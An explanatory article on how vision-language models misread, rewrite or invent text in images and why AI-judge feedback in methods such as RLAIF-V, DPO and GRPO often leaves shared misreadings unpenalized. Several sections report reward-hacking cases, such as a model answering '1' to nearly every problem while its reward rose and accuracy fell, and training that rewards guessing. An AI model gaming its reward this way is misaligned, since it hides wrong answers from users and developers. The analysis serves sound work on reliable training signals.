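# Misread text in images and why AI feedback often fails to correct it

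## How AI feedback trains models that read text in images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to transcribe scans, read totals off receipts and answer questions about charts. Developers first train a model on large collections of images with matching text, and then often refine it on feedback. The model being trained, here called the student, writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores or ranks them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second vision-language model, called the judge, often does the grading. The judge's scores or rankings are AI feedback.

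The model that gives feedback also has to read the image. If it misreads a number in the same way as the model being trained, it gives the wrong answer a high score.

In *Reasoning-OCR*, a set of 150 questions that require reasoning over text in images, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o misreading a price on a listing for toy shotguns. The task was to find the least a buyer with $50 could pay for as many guns as possible, given 20% off for two or more. GPT-4o read one price, set in small type, as 28.86 instead of 28.88. It added that to the price of the cheapest gun, 24.97, took off the discount and answered $43.06. The correct price gives $43.08, but someone checking only the arithmetic would accept GPT-4o's answer because the calculation is right.

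### From pixels to words

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a model they built to read blurry text, describe the standard design. Software cuts the image into small square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the projector, converts those lists into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Each choice depends on the image, on the prompt and on everything written so far:

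P(answer | image, prompt) = P(token 1 | image, prompt) × P(token 2 | image, prompt, token 1) × …

No step in this chain requires the model to identify each character before it moves on. The next token depends on both the pixels and what the model has learned about which text usually comes next. In Tang and Shin's example, "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts" on food packaging, so a model can write "Calories" correctly even when the word is too blurred to read.

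An idealized calculation shows how a character's shape and the surrounding words combine to determine the reading. Suppose a crisp scan favors the printed character over another by 1,000 to 1, while the surrounding words favor the other by 50 to 1. Multiplying the odds favors the printed character by 20 to 1. If the scan is so blurred that the pixels favor the printed character by only 2 to 1, the combined odds favor the other character by 25 to 1. Nobody programs this multiplication into a network, and real models can rely on context more than it would justify. Context offers little help with the last digit of a price, so the model has to rely on the shape, and a second model given the same smudge has the same few candidates to choose from.

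### How a digit loses its shape

Much of the damage happens before the model receives the image. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,481 × 3,507 pixels, with characters about 30 to 35 pixels high, according to *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Many services shrink a page of that size to save computation. For GPT-4o, OpenAI first fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, then reduces its shorter side to 768 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives limits for Claude models on the image's long side and its number of patches. For the A4 scan, the published rules work out roughly as follows.

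| Model and setting | Page arrives as (pixels) | Character height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,481 × 3,507 (unchanged) | 30–35 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,620 × 2,300 | 20–23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,340 × 1,890 | 16–19 |
| Earlier Claude models | 924 × 1,306 | 11–13 |
| GPT-4o, default | 768 × 1,085 | 9–11 |

An 8 differs from a 6 mainly at the upper right, where the 8 has a stroke and the 6 has a gap. If the gap takes up a quarter of the digit's height, it measures about eight pixels in the scan and two or three after GPT-4o's resizing. In print half as large, the resized gap is about one pixel. Shrinking blends neighboring pixels, so a one-pixel gap turns gray and the two digits look nearly the same. The patches are much larger than the gap, at 28 pixels square for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra. A five-character price with digits 10 pixels high is about as wide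 as one patch, so the encoder represents the whole price, and perhaps part of the next line, with one or two lists of numbers.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes on plain gray backgrounds. On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read half the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, the letters had to be between 11 and 27 pixels high in the original image, depending on the model and setting, and OpenAI's default setting rejected the image. Vohra and Xu also ran two Claude models under both of Anthropic's image size limits. The looser limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on the largest background, so if shrinking were the whole explanation, the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times larger under the stricter limit. They measured 1.73 for one model and 1.78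 for the other. This is close to direct proof that shrinking explains the effect for Claude, but it doesn't explain it for every model. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest readable size grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three backgrounds that its host did not shrink.

The condition of the text matters at least as much. On clean, computer-generated eye charts, Tang and Shin found that most current models read 90% of characters correctly at sizes down to about 5 pixels, while GPT-4o needed 7.2. On video of real household objects, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels. Ordinary print on a crisp A4 scan should therefore still be legible to GPT-4o after resizing, at 9 to 11 pixels. Print half that size shrinks to about 5 pixels, too small for GPT-4o to read reliably, and text in a phone photo of a crumpled receipt becomes hard to read at much larger sizes. A judge that receives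 the page under the same size limit as the student loses the same detail.

### OCR engines and OCR-specialized models

An OCR engine is a traditional program for recognizing characters that doesn't use a large language model. Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, first locates the text on the page, then reads it one line at a time with a small neural network. It isn't given the user's question. It also works on the full scan, without the limit of a service's patch budget, but it needs fairly large type. iDigBio's *Resolution Requirements*, a guide to digitizing text, relays the advice that a lower-case x should be at least 20 pixels high.

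OCR engines do badly on poor images because they have so little context to draw on. Tang and Shin scored transcripts from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlapped with the correct ones. Google's commercial engine scored 0.822 on the sharp opening frames of their videos, and the smaller Hawkeye model scored 0.892. Across all frames, most of which were filmed from farther away, the Tesseract engine's score fell to 0.162 and Hawkeye's only to 0.728. Hawkeye had the advantage of training on similar footage. The score also doesn't distinguish words a model read from words it correctly guessed from their neighbors.

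OCR-specialized models fall between the two. They are vision-language models trained mainly to transcribe documents, but they generate text with a language model, so they can still fill in text that is illegible in the image. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) tests this by comparing accuracy on normal text with accuracy on the same text with its characters shuffled. For one such model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the gap was 3.6% at full resolution and 31.0% at a resolution of 448. Shuffled text is also unfamiliar input, so the gap overstates or understates reliance on context by an unknown amount. Still, the gap grew as the image got worse, as one would expect if the model were relying more on context and less on the pixels.

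### Three kinds of misreading

The misread price on the receipt is an example of a confused character. The print is too small or too blurred for the model to tell two similar characters apart, and it picks the wrong one, with little influence from context.

Rewriting is a different failure, in which the model changes text that is legible. If the bottom line of the receipt begins with the typing error "TOTLA", a model that transcribes it as "TOTAL" has replaced what is there with what would normally be there. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *OCRBench*, found an early sign of this dependence on familiar words when a model read "Message" correctly but failed on the same letters in the order "egaesMs". Shuffling letters lowered the accuracy of the models of that time by 57.0% on average, against about 4.6% for the best dedicated recognizer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the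 recognizer's method, which identifies each character directly and uses meaning only as an aid. For many users rewriting is harmless or even welcome, but it is a serious fault when the exact characters matter, as with a misspelled name on a contract or a part number that resembles a word.

Models sometimes invent text where the image shows nothing legible. If a coffee stain covers one line of a receipt, a model may supply "Sales tax 2.31", a plausible line for a receipt. On Tang and Shin's videos, the 4-billion-parameter model from which they built Hawkeye added 1.83 words for every word present. Some of those were the model repeating itself in a loop, so the figure doesn't measure invention alone. Models don't always invent text they can't see. When the codes in Vohra and Xu's eye exam were far too small to read, the models claimed to have read them in at most 14% of cases and usually admitted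 that they could not. Unlike a stained receipt, a random code gives a model nothing to guess from.

### Edit distance and word error rate

Researchers usually measure transcription errors with one of two counts. Edit distance is the least number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Word error rate does the same for words and divides by the length of the correct text:

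word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the correct text

Suppose the last line of a receipt is "Total due 28.88" and the model writes "Total due 28.86". One substitution corrects it, so the edit distance is 1, out of 15 characters. One of the three words is wrong, so the word error rate is 33%, which is high only because the line is so short. On a full receipt of 75 words and 400 characters, the same single error gives a character error rate of 0.25% and a word error rate of 1.3%. Most people would call that an excellent transcript, but the total is wrong, and that is what people are most likely to ask about a receipt.

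Error counts can also be high when the meaning hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues noticed that Gemini kept turning the date "02/02/2018" into "2 February 2018", even when told to use the text in the image. The date is still correct, but the edit distance is 11, more than the number of characters in the original, and the word error rate is 300%, since the model replaced one word and added two. Tang and Shin remove capitals and punctuation before they count, so some harmless differences aren't counted as errors, but this kind of clean-up can't separate digits that matter from digits that don't.

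In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well transcription quality predicts correct answers by having models transcribe an image and then solve a problem from their own transcript. Across models and tasks, the correlation between word error rate and accuracy was only 0.163. They suggest that a few critical tokens, such as an operator or a variable name, may matter more than overall quality. The receipt fits that explanation, but the correlation would also be low if most failures came from bad reasoning over good transcripts. Either way, the low correlation is a reason not to treat a low word error rate as a sign that the answers are right.

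### From a verdict to a changed student

Developers commonly use a judge's verdicts to train a student model in one of two ways. The first uses preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same prompt with one labeled as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. RLAIF-V, for example, builds its pairs from another model's verdicts on the separate claims in each answer. The second way is reinforcement learning on a group of answers. The student writes several answers, each gets a score, and training encourages those above the group's average and discourages those below it. Tang and Shin trained Hawkeye this way, with eight transcripts per video frame, but without a judge. They used a verifiable reward, which is a score that a fixed rule computes from a known correct answer. Their rule measured the word overlap described above.

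Both methods adjust the student using only the judge's verdicts. Suppose half of the eight answers have 28.88 and half have 28.86, and the judge gives all of them 9 out of 10. The wrong price then goes unpenalized, and the student learns nothing about the digit. If the judge misreads the price as 28.86 and gives the four answers with 28.88 lower scores, training pushes the student away from the correct reading.

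How likely the judge is to miss a misread price depends on whether it scores one answer or compares two. When it scores a single answer, it has only the image and the question for comparison. It has to find the price on the receipt and read it unprompted, because a fluent answer with correct sums gives no sign of a mistake. When it compares two answers and one has 28.88 while the other has 28.86, the difference at least shows which part of the receipt to reread. If both misread the price as 28.86, the judge will choose based on something else, such as tone or length, and the misreading will enter the training data as part of the preferred answer.

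The third form is scoring against a reference answer. Given the correct price, the judge only has to compare two short texts and doesn't need the image. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 in this way to evaluate answers on two of their datasets, where a strict match would have rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Whoever writes the reference must then read the text correctly. Tang and Shin had GPT-5 transcribe a sharp view of each object. People then checked the labels for 280 videos and 277 photos, and changed 20% of the video labels and 56% of the photo labels. Most of the photo labels they changed had left text out. People did not check the training labels in this way. Each training label also covers a whole video, so a late, blurred frame may be paired with text it no longer shows. Tang and Shin acknowledge that this would reward guessing.

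## A calculation of when a misreading goes unpenalized

A judge can fail to penalize a misread price because it misreads the price the same way as the student, or because it reads the price differently but still doesn't mark the answer down. Separating these causes lets us calculate how many misreadings go unpenalized and see which cause training could make worse. Both can occur in RLAIF-V, an early method that later developers built on.

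### RLAIF-V and the claim "the total is 28.86"

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, wanted to improve open vision-language models without human labels or feedback from a proprietary model. In one setup LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, judged the answers of LLaVA 1.5, with 7 billion. In the other, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM judged its own answers. Suppose the student describes a receipt with a printed total of 28.88, and some of its answers give 28.86. The method then works like this:

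1. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings and different random seeds. Because one model wrote them all, they are similar in style, and the comparison depends mostly on content.
2. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions. "The total is 28.86" becomes a claim of its own.
3. A language model turns the claim into a yes/no question: "Is the total 28.86?"
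4. The judge looks at the receipt and answers. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. Each answer's score is minus the number of its rejected claims. Two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt.

The student trains on the pairs, writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each.

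Splitting answers into claims helps because the question in step 3 directs the judge to the total. People who checked the pairs found the preferred answer at least as good as the other in 96.7% of pairs built from claims, compared with 66.7% of pairs built by scoring whole answers. But the question also contains the wrong number. If the last digit is a smudge that could be a 6 or an 8, the judge may say yes to either version, and a "yes" at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%.

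Even if the judge says "no" to the wrong total, the answer containing it may not lose. The "no" lowers that answer's score by one point, the same as any other rejected claim. If the judge also rejects a claim about the shop's logo in the answer with the correct total, the scores are equal and the method discards the pair.

### What the 80.7% measures

Yu and colleagues' main result is an 80.7% reduction in object hallucination, meaning mentions of objects that aren't in the picture. On a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of LLaVA 1.5's answers with such a mention fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the judge's own rate of 12.6%. The benchmark covers common objects, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at reading a receipt.

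The training prompts did include questions about text in images. Of the benchmarks, only RefoMB, which Yu and colleagues built themselves, has separate results for text reading, with 39 of its 360 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4V, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the tested model's answer is more trustworthy. The larger part of the benchmark has 28 text-reading instructions:

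| Student and judge | Text reading, before → after | All tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, judged by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 33.9% → 37.5% | 36.8% → 44.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B, judged by itself | 33.9% → 32.1% | 45.4% → 54.8% |

Across 28 instructions, the 7B model gained the equivalent of one win in text reading, and the 12B model lost half a win. Both models improved on the other 11 instructions, again by about one win or less. These numbers are too small to show that RLAIF-V failed to improve reading, but they provide little evidence that it succeeded, even though overall trustworthiness clearly rose.

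In this test, GPT-4 used long, human-corrected written descriptions instead of the images, because Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V misperceived images too often to be a reliable evaluator. The judges that produced the training data had no such descriptions.

### Changes since RLAIF-V

In *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same research group kept RLAIF-V for reducing hallucination but added rewards based on known answers for material including documents, tables and charts. Fixed rules check short answers. For longer answers, the reward depends on the probability the student assigns to the reference answer.

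In *StepX-Edge*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read phone screens. They put each claim to three different judges and required two to accept it. They also asked about its negation and dropped the claim if the verdicts conflicted. This catches a judge that accepts every claim, but not one that confidently misreads a total as 28.86, because that judge will accept "the total is 28.86" and reject "the total is not 28.86". For transcription, they used a formula that compares each extracted field with the known text. The *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) similarly uses rule-based rewards for locating and transcribing text, and a language model as judge for translation and questions about text.

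Other methods still use a model to check the student's reading of the image. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to pick out an answer's claims about the image and flag the wrong ones. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), the student first describes the image, then tries to answer the question from the description alone. The description is rewarded if the answer is correct, so a misread price lowers the reward only when the known answer depends on it.

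### The unpenalized share

Let c be the chance that the judge shares the student's misreading. Let m be the chance that a judge that does not share it still fails to lower the score. The share of misreadings that go unpenalized is then

u = c + (1 − c) × m

In an invented example, a student misreads 60 prices, with c = 0.3 and m = 0.2. The judge shares 18 of the misreadings and lets about 8 of the other 42 pass. About 26 therefore go unpenalized, so u = 0.44. The table lists u for other invented values.

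| | m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| c = 0.3 | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| c = 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 80% |

A prompt that tells the judge to check every number may reduce m, but u can't fall below c. To lower c, a developer has to change what the judge reads, for example by providing a sharper image or a separate transcript.

The formula assumes that a shared misreading always passes. That is usually reasonable, but a judge may reject the claim by chance, or mark the answer down because the items don't add up to the misread total. In those cases u is lower than the formula gives.

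Using the formula for prediction also assumes that c and m are the same on new images as on the images where they were measured. They probably depend heavily on the image. Suppose half of the 60 misreadings come from blurred receipts with c = 0.6 and half from sharp ones with c = 0, while m stays at 0.2. The total that goes unpenalized is still 26, but 20 of those are on blurred receipts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports this kind of concentration in training on programming tasks. The flawed tests did no measurable harm on average, yet close to half of the reward they wrongly gave went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict from the code. Tests that plant errors in correct answers have a related limit, since they measure a mixture of c and m only for errors that the testers chose.

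The values of c and m also change during training. Suppose training removes half of the 34 misreadings that the judge penalizes and leaves the other 26 alone. The student now makes 43 errors, and u has risen to 61%. A developer who relies on the judge would see errors fall by half, although the true number has fallen by 28%.

### What a misread price does to a preference pair

An unpenalized error can persist or become more common, depending on the answers the judge compares it with. The table covers two answers that are identical or differ only in the total, and assumes that the judge acts on what it reads.

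| Totals in the two answers | Total the judge reads | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 28.86 and 28.86 | 28.86 or 28.88 | None |
| 28.88 and 28.86 | 28.88 | Right |
| 28.88 and 28.86 | 28.86 | Reversed |

RLAIF-V and many other methods train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss that training tries to reduce is

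loss = −log σ(d), where d = β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

Here π is the probability that the student gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference copy of the model, and β is a constant. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns d into a number between 0 and 1. The value d measures how far training has moved the student toward the preferred answer. A pair's effect on training is proportional to σ(−d), so a pair matters less once the student has learned it.

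If both answers give the wrong total, 28.86, and are otherwise equally good, RLAIF-V discards the pair because their scores are equal. If another claim makes the scores differ, RLAIF-V keeps the pair, but the wrong total is in both answers, so its effect on d mostly cancels. The cancellation isn't exact, because the probability of each digit depends on the text before it.

A reversed pair does more damage. At the start, d is 0, and the pair pushes the student toward 28.86 as hard as a correct label would have pushed it away. If training then moves the student toward correct readings, so that d is 2 for correctly labeled pairs and −2 for reversed ones, the pushes become proportional to 0.12 and 0.88, and one reversed pair pushes as hard as about seven correct ones.

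The student can still learn the right reading if enough labels are correct. If a fraction ε of otherwise interchangeable pairs has reversed labels, the loss is lowest at d = log((1 − ε)/ε). With 20% reversed, d is about 1.4, which still favors the right reading. At 50%, d is 0, and above that the student learns the wrong reading.

Researchers have proposed several methods for handling noisy labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for labels that flip at random at a known rate, ε. The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, so it breaks down when half the labels are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead estimates a reliability weight for each comparison. In its tests, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

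*PLC-DPO* (2026) comes closest to the cases in the table because it treats each pair as correct, reversed or tied. It infers which from how far the student has already shifted toward one answer. This helps when the judge makes an error that the student does not. But when both read 28.86, the student's preference may confirm the reversed label.

### Equal and reversed rewards in a group

Reinforcement learning on a group of answers often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write an answer's advantage over its group as

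advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If all eight answers in a group get the same score, whether high or low, every advantage is zero and so is the update, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives.

Now suppose one of the eight answers has the correct total and seven have 28.86, and the judge gives 1 to answers that match its own reading and 0 to the rest. If the judge reads the receipt correctly, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get −0.4. If it reads 28.86, the correct answer gets −2.6 and the others get +0.4. The penalty for a correct answer is larger when fewer of the answers are correct.

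A perfect judge can't help much either if the student almost never reads the price correctly. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N answers contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N, where p is the chance of success. With eight answers, 57% of groups are mixed when p = 0.1, but only 8% are when p = 0.01. Groups that aren't mixed produce no update.

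Rad and colleagues also calculated how much error GRPO tolerates. Their measure, J, is the share of correct answers that receive a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. In the example with 60 misreadings, the share of wrong answers rewarded is u, or 0.44. If the judge rewards 90% of correct answers, J is 0.46. In their theory, reward errors slow learning but don't stop it while J is positive. At zero the student stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on Python programming with artificial reward errors showed the same boundary. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that leniency alone is less harmful than it looks because subtracting the group average cancels any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally often.

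This is reassuring about a judge that misses 44% of errors, but the theory applies to each prompt separately. If the judge always misreads a receipt's total as 28.86, it rewards every answer with that total and none with the correct one. J is then −1 for that receipt, even if the judge's average across prompts is good.

### Random slips and shared errors

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps if its errors are random. If a judge has a 30% chance of misreading any receipt each time it looks, the majority of nine independent readings is wrong about 10% of the time. If it instead misreads the same 30% of receipts every time, the majority verdict is still wrong on that 30%. On a receipt that the judge misreads 60% of the time, taking the majority of nine readings raises the error rate to 73%.

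Real judges seem to give similar scores each time they are run. In *MÖVE* (2026), a text benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula that separates these sources of variation. More data shrinks the random terms, but the term for judge bias depends only on the number of different judges. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates the number of independent votes from k judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation of their errors. For nine judges on a text task, φ was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes.

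Taking more samples from the student doesn't remove a shared error either. Some methods for training on math problems have no judge and reward whichever answer the student gives most often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that going from 16 to 64 samples per problem made training steadier. But on a harder set, where the majority was almost always wrong, the student's answers became increasingly alike and its accuracy fell to zero. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems where the answer is 1. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such failures feed themselves. When a wrong answer is the most common, it is rewarded, so the student gives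 it more often and its majority grows in the next vote. The student is in effect its own judge here, so these are extreme cases of shared error. They show that this loop can happen, but not how often a separate judge looking at images would cause it.

There is also evidence that many wrong labels do little harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates from majority-vote labels with those from correct answers in math. All the prompts in a batch adjust the same parameters, and a prompt's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the student's answers to it. On 76 prompts where the majority was wrong, the combined update still favored the correct answer in 82% of cases. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of the update. In theory, randomly flipping a share ε of the labels only multiplies the update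 by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% it keeps 40% of its size. Flipping the same share by a rule that rewarded the shortest wrong answers and penalized the longest correct ones did change the direction.

It matters whether the judge and student make the same errors, and also whether those errors point the same way across many images. If both misread a smudged 8 as a 6 on one receipt and a 1 as a 7 on the next, the wrong labels may have little in common and largely cancel. Rewriting is more worrying because the reward favors the same habit each time the judge accepts a familiar word in place of an unusual spelling, or plausible text invented to fill a stain. So a student could improve despite a high u if the errors are scattered digit misreadings, but could learn to ignore what is on the page at a lower u if the errors come from rewriting.

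That prediction comes from text-only math and may not apply to a method like RLAIF-V. Wilson and colleagues found that the signal from correct labels dominates once a batch has more than a few dozen prompts, and they expect problems when training repeats the same prompts until their errors add up. RLAIF-V used batches of eight and went through each round's pairs four times. Many small updates can also average out, but a reversed label in that setup can affect training four times.

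## Experiments on how models misread text

To test whether a model copies text or guesses it, researchers have altered the text on purpose or chosen pages with real mistakes and damage. On an ordinary page, a correct guess gives the same transcript as a faithful copy. The experiments measure how often models replace printed text with more likely wording, and how often they fill in illegible passages.

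### Scrambled words on a clean page

For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from the web, changed about 5% of the characters on each page and printed the result in clear 9-point type. One method shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Another swaps letters for look-alikes, which gives "stsndord", and a third replaces every letter at random, which gives "xkpmewqi". The Chinese pages have no shuffled version, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. The correct transcript is the altered text, so a model that writes "standard" has made an error. All the characters in FaithC4 are visible, unlike in tests such as KIE-HVQA, which blur or cover some of them.

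The 15 systems were eight general-purpose vision-language models, five OCR-specialized models and two OCR engines. The general-purpose models were instructed to extract all the text, with no warning about odd spellings. The table gives the rise in word error rate on English pages, in percentage points, for eight of the systems.

| System | Type | Error rate, clean pages | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random |
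|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | OCR engine | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialized | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialized | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
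| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Scrambling affected 7.3% of the words on an English page, so misreading every scrambled word and nothing else would raise a system's error rate by 7.3 points. The OCR engines' error rates rose by less than 0.8 points, those of the specialized models by 0.1 to 3.4 points, and those of the general models by up to 6.9 points. Accuracy on clean pages doesn't predict these increases. Tesseract, olmOCR-2-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B all have error rates of about 0.3% on clean pages.

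Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each system is biased toward likely wording. Training on documents weakens that bias, and OCR engines have almost none.

The English results mostly fit this explanation, but Gemini-3-Flash is an exception. Although it is a general model, its error rate rose by at most 0.23 points in English, about as little as an engine's, and by up to 2.11 in Korean. Model size doesn't have the expected effect either. In the Qwen3.5 family, scrambling raised the error rate by 0.97 points at 2 billion parameters, 1.48 at 4 billion and 1.44 at 27 billion. Lee and colleagues say that the ranking of the three types holds in all three languages, but it is hard to find in their Chinese results, where Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on altered pages than on clean ones. The specialized model LightOnOCR-2-1B got worse by up to 3.46 points in Chinese.

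Misreading probably depends more on how strong a model's expectations are relative to the evidence in the image than on how strong they are overall. In the earlier odds calculation, a crisp scan favored the printed character so heavily that it outweighed the surrounding words. A model that extracts more from the pixels can therefore have expectations as strong as another model's and still transcribe what is printed. If so, a developer can't judge a model's faithfulness from its size or type, and has to test it on unusual text.

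### How often models restore the original word

To find out what the models wrote in place of scrambled English words, Lee and colleagues sorted the errors by how close they were to the printed word and to the original. Of olmOCR-2-7B's errors, 58.63% restored the original word.

That number is a share of the system's errors, although the paper describes such figures as shares of all altered words. The four categories of error add up to 100%, so they can't include words that a system copied correctly. Tesseract misread only 0.69% of the scrambled words, yet 77% of its total is listed as "close" errors. Multiplying the two published rates gives an estimate of how often each system restores a scrambled word.

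| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restore the original | Scrambled words restored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |

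The estimates are rough, since the first column also counts skipped words. Still, olmOCR-2-7B rewrites about 3 in 100 scrambled words, nowhere near 59.

In an earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested seven systems on 1,706 research papers and software documents. They state that their percentages cover only misread words. When the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, misread a word in the research papers, it restored the original in 69% of cases for scrambled words, 80% for look-alikes and under 1% for random letters. A random string doesn't resemble any particular word, so the model has nothing to restore.

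The same experiment shows why look-alikes are weaker evidence of rewriting. None of Tesseract's errors on scrambled words in the research papers restored the original, compared with 15% of its errors on look-alikes. When an "o" has been printed in place of an "a", an engine can restore the word just by confusing the two shapes. Such confusion is very unlikely to put shuffled letters back in order, so a restored scrambled word is much better evidence that the model relied on which word was likely.

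### Errors in words that nobody changed

Most of the additional errors in FaithC4 were in words that Lee and colleagues had not altered. On English pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B misread 2.93% of the unaltered words, 7.3 times its rate of 0.40% on clean pages and the largest increase among the general models. By the same calculation, the error rate of the specialized olmOCR-2-7B rose ninefold, while the two engines' rates were 1.2 to 2.7 times their clean-page rates across the three kinds of alteration.

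An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At its error rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would misread about 2 of the scrambled words and 16 of the others. On a clean page, it would misread about 2 words in total.

Models that restored more scrambled words also tended to make more errors elsewhere, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the two problems have a common cause. Another possibility is that odd spellings sometimes make a model lose its place and skip a line. That could explain why Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on scrambled words, 3.95%, was only a little higher than its rate on the unaltered words next to them. The published rates combine wrong words with missing ones, so they can't be used to check this. If the effect extends to numbers, a misprint at the top of a receipt could make a model more likely to get the total wrong.

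FaithC4 never alters digits, so it provides little evidence on whether models confuse an 8 with a 6. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes such as "B0CNSR37BD". They scored each system from 0 to 100% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. Five models that read the images directly had a median score of 68.6%, with scores from 35.3% to 93.8%. Systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93.5%. Claude is probably much better at finding the codes in a document than the small models that worked directly from images, so this comparison doesn't isolate reading ability. Systems with larger increases in error on FaithC4's random strings also generally did worse on the codes, with a rank correlation of −0.76, which suggests that the artificial test measures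 something that matters on real documents.

### Inside a model that rewrites

To see where rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model what the word was, then repeated this with the three altered versions of the word. For each altered version, they compared the model's internal state just before it began to answer with its state at the same point for the original. A similarity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

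The states were almost identical up to layer 12. They became less similar from layer 16, and at the last layer the average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters. The researchers also measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its input, and found that in some layers the model gave about twice as much weight to a scrambled word as to the original. They conclude that the model detects the change and rewrites the word anyway.

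The model restored 20 of 409 scrambled words. Nineteen of them were in the quarter of words whose final state had changed least, which is nearly one in five of the words in that quarter. The model restored between 8% and 10% of words with four to six letters and none of the 138 words with eight or more. Lee and colleagues infer that the model rewrites an altered word when the word leaves the model's state close to the original, and that long scrambled words move the state too far.

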